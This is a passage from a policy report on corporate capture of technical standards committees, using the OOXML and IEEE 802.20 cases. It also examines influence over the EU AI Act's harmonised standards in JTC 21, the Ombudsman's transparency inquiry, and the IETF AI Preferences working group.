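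Selection by delay also works only if the sponsor with the better proposal can wait longer than its rivals. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that small companies often need a standard more urgently than large ones, so the contest may favour large companies' proposals regardless of quality. Their calculation also leaves out everyone outside the negotiations. If each month without a testing rule exposes the public to unsafe models, the argument should end earlier than the sponsors' own gains and losses would suggest.

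## How can a company capture a committee?

Capture requires lasting control of a committee, while blocking and delay only stop it from acting. To gain that control, a company can try to change who votes, who runs the meetings, who writes the text or who can afford to stay. Some of these methods leave a public record, such as a membership list, but others leave almost none.

### Recruiting voters: Office Open XML

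The most visible way is to bring in new members shortly before a vote rather than persuade the existing ones, since the membership list shows who joined and when. The US Supreme Court considered this tactic in the *Allied Tube* case. Companies can't vote in ISO and IEC ballots, so a company using the tactic there has to recruit countries, or recruit companies to join the national committees that decide each country's position.

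The best-known dispute of this kind concerned Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format of Microsoft Office. Some government customers insisted on standard formats (Griffiths, 2007, in *Consensus*), and a rival format, ODF, was already an international standard. Microsoft gave its specification to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it and in December 2006 submitted it to JTC 1, the joint ISO/IEC committee for information technology. Ecma used a "fast track" with a one-month review and a five-month ballot.

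JTC 1 had 30 participating members when the process began and 41 six months later, according to Computerworld's *Critics*. Malta and Côte d'Ivoire appeared on the list in the last three days, ConsortiumInfo's *P Country Upgrades Continue* reported. All national bodies could already vote on the draft, but upgrading put these countries' votes into the smaller count of participating members, where the draft needed two thirds in favour.

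The draft still failed. According to *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007), Cover Pages' copy of ISO's announcement, 53% of participating members' votes were in favour when the ballot closed on 2 September 2007, and 26% of all votes were negative, just over the limit of a quarter. ConsortiumInfo's *Name’n and Shame’n Where the Credit is Due* counts at least seven yes votes from the 11 members that upgraded late. At most 41 participating members voted, so without those seven votes support among them would have been below 45%.

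The subcommittee for document formats, SC 34, grew as well, from 23 members at the end of 2006 to 48, according to LXer's *P Country Upgrades Continue*, a repost from ConsortiumInfo. BetaNews' *Open XML Negatively Impacting ISO Standards Body* (2007) found that Poland was the only one of 11 new participating members to vote yes or no in the next three SC 34 ballots, none of which concerned OOXML. Colombia abstained twice and the others didn't return a ballot. These countries seem unlikely to have joined out of a general interest in document formats, though the record doesn't show who, if anyone, asked them to join.

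Both sides lobbied. Griffiths quotes a paper in which South Africa's standards body complained that local branches of multinationals had asked it to support fast-moving submissions that involved no South African company. It also complained of intense lobbying for negative votes. The more serious allegations are less well supported. Griffiths relays second-hand reports that Microsoft and its supporters had packed the national committees in Italy and Portugal. FFII (2007), a group that opposed OOXML, alleged "purchasing of votes" in Sweden, which it said Microsoft had admitted. It also said that Microsoft's competitors had been kept out of a Portuguese meeting for lack of chairs.

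Microsoft conceded on 4 September that the ballot had failed, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Loses, Spins Open XML Vote*. In Microsoft's *Open XML Moves Towards The Ballot Resolution Meeting*, an employee wrote that the response to the countries' comments had to be professional and comprehensive. The 3,500 comments covered just over 1,000 separate issues. At a five-day meeting in Geneva in February 2008, countries discussed the issues they considered most important and settled the rest by voting. They then had 30 days to change their ballot votes.

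This time the draft passed, with 75% of participating members' votes in favour and 14% of all votes negative. ISO (2008) attributed the change to the revisions. That is at least partly right, since Denmark, for example, switched to yes after the draft changed, according to ABC News' *Voting Continues on Microsoft's OOXML*. It is harder to say whether the late upgrades decided the result. Without seven of its yes votes, the draft would still have reached two thirds if at least 28 of the 41 participating members voted for or against. If more than seven upgraded members voted yes, that minimum would be higher.

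Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but too few members of the ISO and IEC management boards supported the appeals, and the standard went ahead. Venezuela was one of the countries that had upgraded their membership late and voted yes in September, so whoever encouraged these countries to join couldn't count on them for long. That makes OOXML a poor example of capture under this report's definition. The countries may have been recruited to win one ballot, and their membership later made it hard for SC 34 to get enough votes for its ordinary work.

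### Consultants and affiliates: IEEE 802.20

In committees where individuals vote, a company can hire consultants who are already members or who join for the purpose. Each consultant formally counts as an independent member. The connection becomes apparent only if they disclose who pays them or someone notices that they always vote the same way.

IEEE's 802.20 working group was writing a mobile broadband standard. Qualcomm submitted a proposal in October 2005, and by January the group had narrowed its choice to a joint proposal from Qualcomm and Kyocera, according to the timeline in Urgent Communications' *A Battle Royale* (2006). That month an Intel engineer alleged that 20 or more consultants were voting improperly as a bloc. The proposal won majorities in March and May, but Intel and Motorola appealed, arguing that the group had barely considered their drafts.

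Jerry Upton, chair of the IEEE 802.20 working group, was supposedly an independent consultant but later disclosed that he was consulting for Qualcomm, IT World Canada reported. Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard* estimated that Qualcomm held between two thirds and three quarters of the votes. Under a 75% approval rule, a company with that share can block any proposal and needs few or no allies to pass its own.

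On 5 May 2006 the IEEE Standards Association warned members of the 802.20 group that disclosures of affiliation had been "materially incomplete" and that it was concerned the group had become dominated (memo reproduced in Mills, 2006, *Update on IEEE 802.20*). Its standards board suspended the group on 8 June because three appeals were pending in an unusually bitter dispute and a preliminary investigation had found a lack of transparency, possible "dominance" and other irregularities (Mills, 2006, *Status of 802.20*). The suspension also saved members from working on decisions that an appeal might overturn.

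In September the board announced a reorganisation with new officers, new balloting committees and stricter disclosure of affiliations, according to TMCnet. RCR Wireless' *20 working group officers dismissed after in-fighting about standard* reported that the old officers were dismissed and that the suspension, due to end on 1 October, continued until the board approved a new chair. The voting rules changed on 17 July 2007, according to O'Reilly's *IEEE 802.20 Mobile-Fi*. Each entity now had one vote, whereas members had previously voted as individuals regardless of their employer (Murph, 2007).

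This case is much closer to capture than OOXML. The alleged control covered the chair as well as the votes, it lasted for several meetings, and the body's own board thought it serious enough to replace the officers. But the companies that complained had a stake in the outcome. Intel was backing a rival standard, 802.16e, so it benefited from any delay to 802.20. According to Urgent Communications, Qualcomm had itself helped slow 802.20 earlier, when the likely winner was a technology owned by Flarion. It then bought Flarion and wanted the standard finished by the end of the year.

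Voting by company would reduce 20 Qualcomm consultants to one vote, but only if the IEEE knows they work for Qualcomm. The new voting rule therefore depends on the stricter disclosure rule. Without it, a consultant with a one-person firm could claim to be a separate entity.

Engineers who vote as individuals may still vote with their employer. In *Shaping Standards*, Jakobs surveyed people who had played an important part in 802.11, the IEEE's Wi-Fi group, with 16 open questions. Most agreed that a company's representatives usually supported its proposal. One respondent wrote that those who didn't tended to be missing from the next meeting, and another remembered someone who successfully opposed his own company and afterwards lost or left his job. When a large company bought a smaller one with an opposing technology, the smaller company's people stayed on the committee and voted with their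 new employer.

Even a vote against an employer's position could be tactical. Some members cast one to look fair-minded, or because only someone on the winning side could later ask the group to reconsider. Jakobs concluded that individual membership made no big difference. The survey was small and did not count votes, so it is better evidence that these things happen than of how often they happen.

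### Chairs, editors and hired veterans

A company gains influence when its employee is a committee's chair or editor, because the chair judges consensus and the editor words the text. The names of chairs and editors are usually public, but most of their small choices aren't, so outsiders can see that a company holds a post but not how it uses it. In *Hydrolevel*, another US Supreme Court case, committee officers had used their position against a competitor.

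Companies can also hire people who are already well connected on a committee. *Social Capital for Hire* (Dokko and Rosenkopf, 2010) studied the mobile telephone committees of the US Telecommunications Industry Association from 1991 to 2000. Attendance lists for 936 meetings included 2,187 people, and the lists and patent records together showed 301 job moves between companies. The study scored each person's connections by how often they had met other representatives at meetings. It measured a company's influence by the number of projects that involved its patents and the number of new projects its employees edited.

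Hiring well-connected people increased the number of both kinds of project. The coefficient was 0.02 in each case, so a company whose new hires brought one standard deviation more connections could expect roughly 50% more projects of each kind. An average company had only 0.16 such projects a year, so a 50% increase is about one extra project every 12 years. Both results passed a one-sided test at the 5% level, which is a fairly lenient standard. The effect shrank once Dokko and Rosenkopf accounted for the company's own connections, which fits their explanation that a new hire helps by making the employer better connected.

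Each company had one vote in these committees no matter how many people it sent, so this influence didn't come from extra votes. But a company planning a big push on a standard might both hire veterans and submit projects as part of that push, and the study can't fully separate the effect of the hiring from the effect of the push.

Dokko and Rosenkopf found that holding a post as chair or vice-chair had no statistically significant effect on either measure, but the estimate is very imprecise. For editorships, the confidence interval runs from about half as many to nearly ten times as many. They treated editorships as a sign of influence because the editor is typically the author, but they didn't test whether editors changed the text in their employers' favour.

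Baron and Kanevskaia's *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* examines who holds leadership positions in standards bodies, which US officials had worried Huawei was taking over. Huawei sent the most people to each of three bodies, the IETF, the IEEE's Wi-Fi group and the mobile standards body 3GPP, which no company had done before. Like other large companies, it was over-represented among working group chairs, but the Chinese share of chairs was well below the Chinese share of attendance.

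In *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, Baron and Kanevskaia (2021) found that experience in standards bodies was the best predictor of becoming a chair, and that Huawei had recruited far more people with this experience than any other company. A company can therefore improve its chances of getting these posts over years of hiring, without breaking any rule. They also argue that a chair's neutrality is critical to a body's legitimacy, but figures on appointments can't show whether the chairs were neutral.

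### Drafts, scope, board seats and hours

A company that writes the first draft of a standard sets the text that everyone else has to argue against. The OOXML fast track was an extreme case because the draft arrived finished. Griffiths quotes an analysis by DIN, the German standards body, which pointed out that national bodies had no vote on whether to take up a fast-track proposal. At the technical ballot they could reject it only for technical reasons, which did not include a lack of need for the standard or the fact that no one else had managed to build a product from it.

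Companies can prepare their drafts together before the committee sees them. *Competing through cooperation*, a study of 3GPP, found that companies that took part in outside consortia contributed more to new specifications. Companies at the centre of the committees could then influence the outcome further by requesting changes to ongoing work. Anyone with access to the successive drafts can compare the first with the last to see whose wording survived, though wording may survive because it was good.

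Narrowing the scope is harder to spot. If a project on outside testing is limited to "publicly released models", models that a developer uses only internally are excluded before anyone has discussed them, and a member who raises them later is out of order. A scope can also be drawn around one product. OOXML's claimed purpose was to support documents produced by Microsoft Office, which left little room for a competing design. The scope statement is normally on record, but it doesn't list what was left out, and people who would have cared about the missing topics may never have joined.

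In a consortium, a company may be able to get a board seat by paying for the top membership tier. The board can decide which working groups exist and when they close, so a company with a seat may be able to stop a testing rule without voting against it. Outsiders can often find the fee schedule and the list of board members, but the board's discussions are usually private, and a proposal it never takes up leaves no voting record.

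Outlasting the other members may be the hardest method to detect, because the only sign is that people stop coming. The telephone committees that Dokko and Rosenkopf studied met nearly twice a week on average over ten years, though no one had to attend every meeting. In 802.11, members earned a vote by attending three of four consecutive plenary meetings and had to keep attending to retain it. A charity whose only expert missed two could lose its vote, while a large company could send a substitute. Attendance affects more than voting rights. In an earlier survey of members of ISO and the ITU (the UN's telecommunications agency), many told Jakobs and colleagues that speaking at the meeting was the biggest influence on technical decisions. One said that an absent person's view didn't count, however correct it was. Attendance lists can show that a consumer group stopped coming in the second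 year, but not whether it ran out of money or was satisfied with the draft.

### Capture in news about AI policy

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, have made the most detailed list so far of how AI companies might capture regulation. It has 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and private meetings
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who move to the companies they regulated
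- market influence
- elusion of law, such as ignoring or misreading existing rules
- influence over research and public debate

Companies can influence standards in several ways. A consortium can dictate practices without involving other relevant stakeholders, or a dominant company can set them alone. Companies can also lobby or sponsor conferences, but this report counts those activities as capture only when they lead to control.

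Birhane and colleagues applied the list to 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a pool of 100 that they had collected and shared among themselves. For the other 75, they searched Google News for three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around AI summits and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and got 24,629 results. They narrowed these to 683 Reuters articles with certain words in their titles, cut those to 181 by checking the titles manually, and sampled 75 of the remaining articles.

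The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, but none in 11 of the Reuters articles. How they chose the articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of their own collection but in 3% of the Reuters articles. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They discussed their differences and dropped labels they couldn't agree on.

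A sample like this can show that journalists have reported a tactic, but not how common the tactic is or whether it changed a rule. Birhane and colleagues make no causal claims. The sample is especially weak on standards, because a reporter covering an AI summit is unlikely to notice who edited a draft in a working group. That may be why neither of the standards mechanisms was among the ten most frequent.

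### Influence earned by expertise

Companies often get their way in committees because they know more. One of Jakobs's respondents put manufacturers at 90% of attendance in 802.11, where they were also the most influential members. They had spent heavily on research, brought good proposals and sent respected people. Small companies with very good engineers also got plenty of attention. The result was Wi-Fi, which works on equipment from thousands of companies.

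The best argument for heavy company participation is that manufacturers know which requirements they can build and test, lose money if the standard fails, and watch one another. Several respondents said that the 802.11 group was wary of a design that one company had already built, and sometimes changed it so that no company had a head start. One wrote that "No four organizations can make 802.11 do anything." In 802.20, an Intel engineer complained about the consultants, while a charity might not have had anyone in the room to notice them.

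Unlike capture, expertise has to persuade people who are free to refuse. A company that relies on expertise will lose when its argument is bad and have to change its draft when someone finds a fault, while a company with three quarters of the votes can win anyway and leave the draft unchanged. Either can produce a long run of decisions in one company's favour, so such a run is weak evidence of capture by itself. The evidence is much stronger if the company also won when its technical case was poor, or if its supporters hid who was paying them.

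Hired veterans are a mixed case, because they bring both knowledge and connections. Dokko and Rosenkopf counted new hires' patents as a rough measure of knowledge and found that patents had no significant effect on influence, but connections did. This suggests that the influence came from more than expertise, although patents are a weak measure of how well someone understands a standard.

The argument from rivalry also holds only if the companies want different things. Qualcomm and Intel were selling competing technologies, so each had a reason to expose the other. Frontier developers compete for customers, but all of them might prefer ten days of outside testing to 30. If they do, none of them has a reason to object when a committee of their employees settles on ten, and any objection has to come from members with far less money to spend on attending.

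## What has happened in AI standards committees so far?

Outsiders have studied JTC 21 more closely than any other AI standards committee. It writes the European standards that support the EU's AI Act. These mainly concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, because a separate code of practice covers general-purpose models. JTC 21 doesn't publish its membership list or minutes, so campaigners and researchers have had to estimate who takes part, interview members and piece together how the main disputes ended.

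### Who sits on JTC 21?

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, contains the most detailed public count of JTC 21's participants. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the committee's secretariat for a list and got no answer. It then searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, and added others named in colleagues' posts or in sources such as conference pages. This produced 143 names.

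| Represented | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together had 78 people, or 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which had only one person there. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

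The list is incomplete, since the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If the total was 200 and none of the 57 missing people worked for a company or consultancy, the share who did would fall from 55% to 39%. If all 57 did, it would rise to 68%. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more reason than a civil servant to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some members were more likely than others to advertise their role.

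The Commission agreed that industry was still in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards. It also said that civil society clearly had more experts working on these standards than on standards for other safety laws. But a year later, the Commission said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent to members in March 2025.

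The Commission didn't define "independents". If many consultants chose that label, both counts could be right, since only 38% of the people on the LinkedIn list worked directly for corporations. But consultants may have corporate clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs or pays that person. The IEEE had the same problem with Qualcomm's consultants in 802.20 and responded with stricter disclosure.

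National bodies cast the votes, so the committees that advise them may matter more than JTC 21's own membership. Industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Civil society representatives made up 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21. A head of delegation has to present the position agreed nationally, but one expert said a delegate could still influence others by supporting a proposal without enthusiasm or asking a question at the right moment.

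Some interviewees described companies coordinating across borders. One watched people from seven countries express very similar opinions, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who used to follow JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, also saw experts from one company defend each other's comments while holding seats for different countries. These accounts are plausible and fit what happened in 802.20, but they come from a small set of interviews by a group that was already critical of the process.

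Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21 experts for *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, and found that they had very different resources. Those from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money to take part. EU grants reduce the gap a little. The consumer organisation ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, but this money has to cover all their standards work, not just AI.

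Smaller interests hold some important posts. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, provides the convenor of the working group on risk and quality management. The trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. Large companies may still dominate the discussion in these groups, but they don't control every post that involves judging consensus.

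### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

Finding out who influenced a standard requires looking at its text, because membership figures show only who had the opportunity. The quality management standard is the best case for this because both the text that large companies wanted and the outcome are known.

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. An expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard, for this purpose. A Microsoft employee who had edited that standard was also JTC 21's editor for the European project. Companies that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 would presumably have had little more to do to meet the requirement.

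But ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fit the law well. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, said that it dealt with an organisation and its processes, while the Act dealt with products. According to the Commission, the standard also covered a different kind of risk, namely risk to the organisation rather than to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a hiring system unfairly rejected some disabled applicants, for example, a company following the standard's meaning of risk could weigh that harm against the profit from selling the system. Under the Act's meaning, the company would have to reduce the harm to applicants.

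JTC 21 eventually started its own project and went through the international text line by line, changing what didn't suit the Act. The European Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17. JTC 21's project became EN 18286, so the companies that wanted the international standard adopted unchanged didn't get their way. That counts against the claim that they had captured the committee, though they may have won on individual clauses.

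They may also have gained time. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the dispute delayed the start of the quality management work by more than a year, and some of its interviewees suspected that large companies had wanted this. A simpler explanation is that a company that sells in 50 countries saves money if one standard works in all of them. Such a company would have pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 even if it wanted the European standard as soon as possible.

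International texts have influenced other JTC 21 projects too. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards on the committee's work list were highly similar to ISO/IEC ones. Six of the seven ISO/IEC standards with a named editor had an editor from a company. Those companies had the advantage of writing the first draft, but similarity to an ISO/IEC standard doesn't by itself show that a text is bad for the public. The Commission thinks some international standards may suit the AI Act, partly because Europeans helped write them.

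It is also hard to tell why a standard's wording is vague. Gornet argues that standards bodies avoid difficult value judgements by keeping their texts general, and that JTC 21's main standard on trustworthiness may largely repeat what the law already says. A company that wants a weak rule on bias might propose "appropriate measures", but so might an engineer who doesn't know how much bias a court would accept.

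A better test would compare successive drafts with members' comments to see whether comments from large companies were accepted more often than equally sound comments from others. CEN and CENELEC restrict working documents to participating bodies, so only insiders could do this at present.

### Why the standards were late

The delay had other possible causes besides commercial conflict. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, so JTC 21 had to begin before it knew exactly what the standards had to support. The Commission replaced its request in 2025 with one that matched the final law. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together.

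These were also the first harmonised standards meant to show compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier ones dealt with matters such as whether a toy could catch fire. Gornet found that the emphasis on ethics and rights confused technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver quickly. There were several dozen projects and few people to do the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people kept track of the work and at most five wrote standards.

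EN 18286 took about 41 months from the Commission's first request to its citation in the Official Journal. That isn't extraordinary for a new subject, since ISO's deadline can stretch to 48 months. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 may account for a year or more of the 41 months, but it can't easily explain why other standards took even longer.

The delay in finishing the standards helped companies that wanted more time. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. Companies had a reason to want harmonised standards finished by then, because without them they would have lacked the presumption of compliance. But the EU postponed the duties so that standards could be put in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products. These are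 delays of 16 and 12 months, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

In the war of attrition described earlier, the postponement reduces what companies lose by waiting. It doesn't prove that any company slowed the work to get it. But companies now know that late standards can delay a law, and they may remember this the next time the Commission requests standards.

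On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). The standard creates a presumption of conformity only with the quality management duties in Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), so providers need other standards for duties such as data governance and human oversight.

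### The October 2025 shortcut

A year before that citation, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had agreed on exceptional measures to finish the main standards by the last quarter of 2026. The measures changed the usual procedure as follows.

| Stage | Usual procedure | Exceptional measures |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A working group writes and agrees the text | A small group of already active experts finalises the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups get them for information and final comments |
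| Enquiry | The public comments and national bodies vote | No change |
| Response to comments | The committee can revise the text before the final vote | If the Enquiry vote is positive, comments wait for the next version |
| Final vote | National bodies vote on the finished text | Skipped if the Enquiry vote is positive |

The boards said they had consulted institutional partners and the organisations that EU law recognises as representing small companies, consumers, workers and the environment. They didn't say whether any of these objected. In an October 2025 headline, the news service MLex described the decision as a "pause of consensus process" with "international fallout" (cited in Hennessy and Mügge, 2026, *European standardization in flux*). The headline doesn't name any objectors either.

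Skipping the final vote makes blocking harder, because opponents who lose at the Enquiry don't get a second chance. But it could also produce more negative votes at the Enquiry. Suppose Germany supports a draft on testing except for one weak clause. Normally it could vote yes at the Enquiry, ask for a change, and vote no in the final vote if the committee ignored the request. Under the exceptional measures, a yes vote may help publish the draft with the weak clause still in it, so Germany has to vote no if it wants the clause changed before publication.

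Capture becomes easier if the small drafting group isn't balanced. One company's expert has to persuade many people in a working group of 60, but in a drafting group of six the same expert might write a whole section, on which the other 54 can only comment. Choosing people who are already active also favours employers that can pay for years of meetings. A weak clause could last, because any replacement would have to pass another ballot.

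One advantage of a small group is that outsiders could check its balance more easily if CEN and CENELEC published the members' names and employers. The boards' announcement included neither. The drafting group doesn't have the final say, since the public can still comment at the Enquiry and the Commission still reviews the finished standard.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September.

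The Commission had said that it wasn't responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote that this seemed difficult to reconcile with recent case law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required disclosure of the ones requested in that case.

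The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). It now accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the standards were drafted. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, where they explained the law and watched for problems but didn't vote on the standards or write them.

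The Commission still opposed releasing the committee's documents. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 ruling doesn't cover drafts or minutes. It also argued that disclosing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. By that reasoning, the public gained a right to see EN 18286 in October 2026, but not the documents that would show how companies influenced it.

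The Commission also rejected the idea of applying the rules for its own expert groups to standards committees. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that sell AI systems and much of the technical knowledge with them. That is a good reason to allow experts with a commercial interest, but not to keep their interests secret, because a rule that made experts name their employers and clients wouldn't exclude anyone. The Commission's only comment on publishing the membership was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

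On 27 November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency around the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to act. The request came a month after the first standard, EN 18286, was cited, so it can do more for the standards still in progress.

### Two legal safeguards

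EU law limits companies' influence on standards requested by the European Commission. Regulation (EU) 2022/2480 lets only national standards bodies make certain decisions, such as whether to accept a request, start the projects needed to meet it, or adopt the finished standard. This was a bigger change for ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, where companies can vote directly. In CEN and CENELEC, national bodies already had the votes, and the main effect was that only the votes of those in the European Economic Area now decide the result.

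The regulation stops a company from voting on its own behalf, but it doesn't cover who may draft the text. Even a company from outside Europe can send experts to a working group through its European offices, or sit on a national committee that instructs the voters.

The second safeguard is Article 41 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or produce a text that falls short, including on fundamental rights. The Commission can do this only if no harmonised standard covering the requirement has been cited and none is expected within a reasonable time. Following a common specification creates the same presumption of compliance as following a harmonised standard.

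This could make blocking much less attractive, because a company that wants no testing rule gains little by defeating a draft if the European Commission then writes a stricter one. But the company has to believe the Commission would do it. In February 2026 the Commission said it wasn't planning any common specifications, although it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It suggested it might publish guidance to fill the gaps. With the legal deadlines also postponed, a company might reasonably have expected a failed draft to bring more time rather than stricter rules.

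Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, want the Commission to use common specifications much more readily. They argue that standards bodies work well for making products compatible or providing minimum health and safety protection, but that AI standards lack adequate public scrutiny and let well-resourced companies weaken protections for other people. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, they propose a "twin track". Standards bodies would keep their work on compatibility and minimum health and safety protection, while the Commission would preside over standards where a provider's interests conflict directly with other people's or where the subject is politically contested.

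The proposal would put an accountable public institution in charge of value judgements such as how much bias is acceptable. But one standard often contains both technical questions and value judgements. How to measure a hiring system's error rate is mostly a technical question, while the maximum acceptable difference in error rates between men and women is a value judgement. Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that someone still has to work out the criteria for choosing a track. Companies would also lobby the Commission instead of the committee, though the Commission would at least have to answer for the result.

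Intervention can do harm even when it improves a standard. Hennessy and Mügge conclude that the EU has several strong ways to interfere in standard-setting, but that using them might damage the integrity and legitimacy of the European system. Companies may send fewer experts to draft standards if they expect the Commission to replace any text it dislikes.

### The IETF's AI Preferences group

The IETF set up a working group on AI preferences in early 2025, with a much smaller task than JTC 21's. The group was to define a standard vocabulary for websites to state how AI developers may use their content, and a way to attach that statement to the content, for example in the robots.txt file that web crawlers already read. Its charter excluded technical enforcement, so a crawler could read a publisher's refusal and ignore it, as many websites had ignored Do Not Track requests.

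The hardest question was which uses the vocabulary should distinguish. Early drafts treated generative AI training as one kind of AI training, so a publisher could refuse it and allow the rest. Search was more difficult because many publishers want to appear in search results but don't want an AI-generated answer to replace a visit to their site. A search engine may use AI both to rank pages and to write such answers. A rule against "AI use" could therefore remove a publisher from search altogether, while an exception for "search" could allow the AI-generated answers it wanted to refuse. The group had not agreed on a vocabulary by its original target date of August 2025.

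Both committees missed their deadlines, even though the IETF group had only a few documents to write and no law to interpret. Companies with a stake in the wording took part in both. But the IETF publishes its drafts, mailing lists and meeting minutes, so anyone can see who proposed a definition of "search", who objected and what the editors changed. Participants don't always reveal who pays them, and private conversations leave no record in either committee. Still, a researcher who suspected a search company of weakening the vocabulary could compare its engineers' proposals with the next draft, which outsiders can't do with JTC 21.

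## How can strategic motives be told from ordinary commercial interest?

A public record like the IETF's can show that a search company weakened a definition, but not why. People who suspect the worst often call such behaviour strategic. In voting theory, a strategic vote is one cast against the voter's true preference, but business research uses the word for roughly anything a company does to improve its competitive position. *Do Ties Really Bind?* (Ranganathan and Rosenkopf, 2014) uses the business meaning for companies that oppose a computing standard because it would devalue their existing partnerships. If those companies would really rather have no standard, their votes against it are sincere in the voting-theory sense.

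When committee members complain about a colleague's motives, they usually mean that the colleague gave a false reason or misused the procedure. They seldom object to the vote itself. On the website Standards University, for example, a participant describes meetings attended by hired "shills" who were told to watch how one person voted and vote the same way.

### Four kinds of opposition

If a developer's engineer says that the 30-day testing rule would cost $5 million per model and votes against it, the developer's opposition is sincere and disclosed. This is ordinary commercial interest, and the committee knows why the developer objects.

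A member can also oppose a proposal sincerely without disclosing an interest in the outcome. A consultant may think that 30 days is too long and say so, without mentioning that the developer is her client. The other members may then give her opinion more weight than they would if they knew who paid her. Under IEEE SA's *Disclosures of Affiliation*, the client counts as an affiliation, as does anyone who directly or indirectly requested, paid for or sponsored her participation.

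A member that hides its real reason for objecting to a rule is still voting sincerely. For example, a developer that raises concerns about theft in order to protect its launch schedule does want the rule to fail.

Only vote-trading necessarily involves strategic votes in the strict sense. Suppose 30 companies vote and eight negative votes block a rule. Seven companies, including developer A, oppose a rule on testing. Seven, including developer B, oppose a rule on reporting accidents. A supports the reporting rule and B supports the testing rule. If every company votes according to its own preferences, each rule gets seven negative votes and passes. But if A and B agree to vote against both rules, each gets eight negative votes and fails.

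Vote trading isn't always harmful. Like many compromises, it lets members give way on the things that matter less to them. The trade between A and B is harmful because it defeats two rules that most members wanted. INCITS, the US committee that Ranganathan and Rosenkopf studied, didn't allow members to discuss future votes, which made such deals harder to arrange. If a body requires a technical reason for a negative vote, the trade also produces two pretextual objections, because each developer has to invent a reason.

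A committee can investigate an undisclosed client or a traded vote by looking for a payment or an agreement. Pretext is harder to establish because the real motive may be unrecorded and known only to a few managers.

### Why the objection itself proves little

A company can raise the same objection to a rule whether the rule is bad or just expensive for the company. For example, a developer would object to a rule requiring 30 days of outside access if that access made theft likely, but it might object in the same words if the access were safe and the delay were expensive. The objection should therefore hardly change the committee's opinion of the rule.

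The same objection is more informative if it comes from a member the rule wouldn't burden, such as a government security agency. The rule also wouldn't burden a developer that already gives testers six weeks, but that developer would gain if its rivals had to delay their launches, so its silence about theft wouldn't be neutral evidence that the rule is safe.

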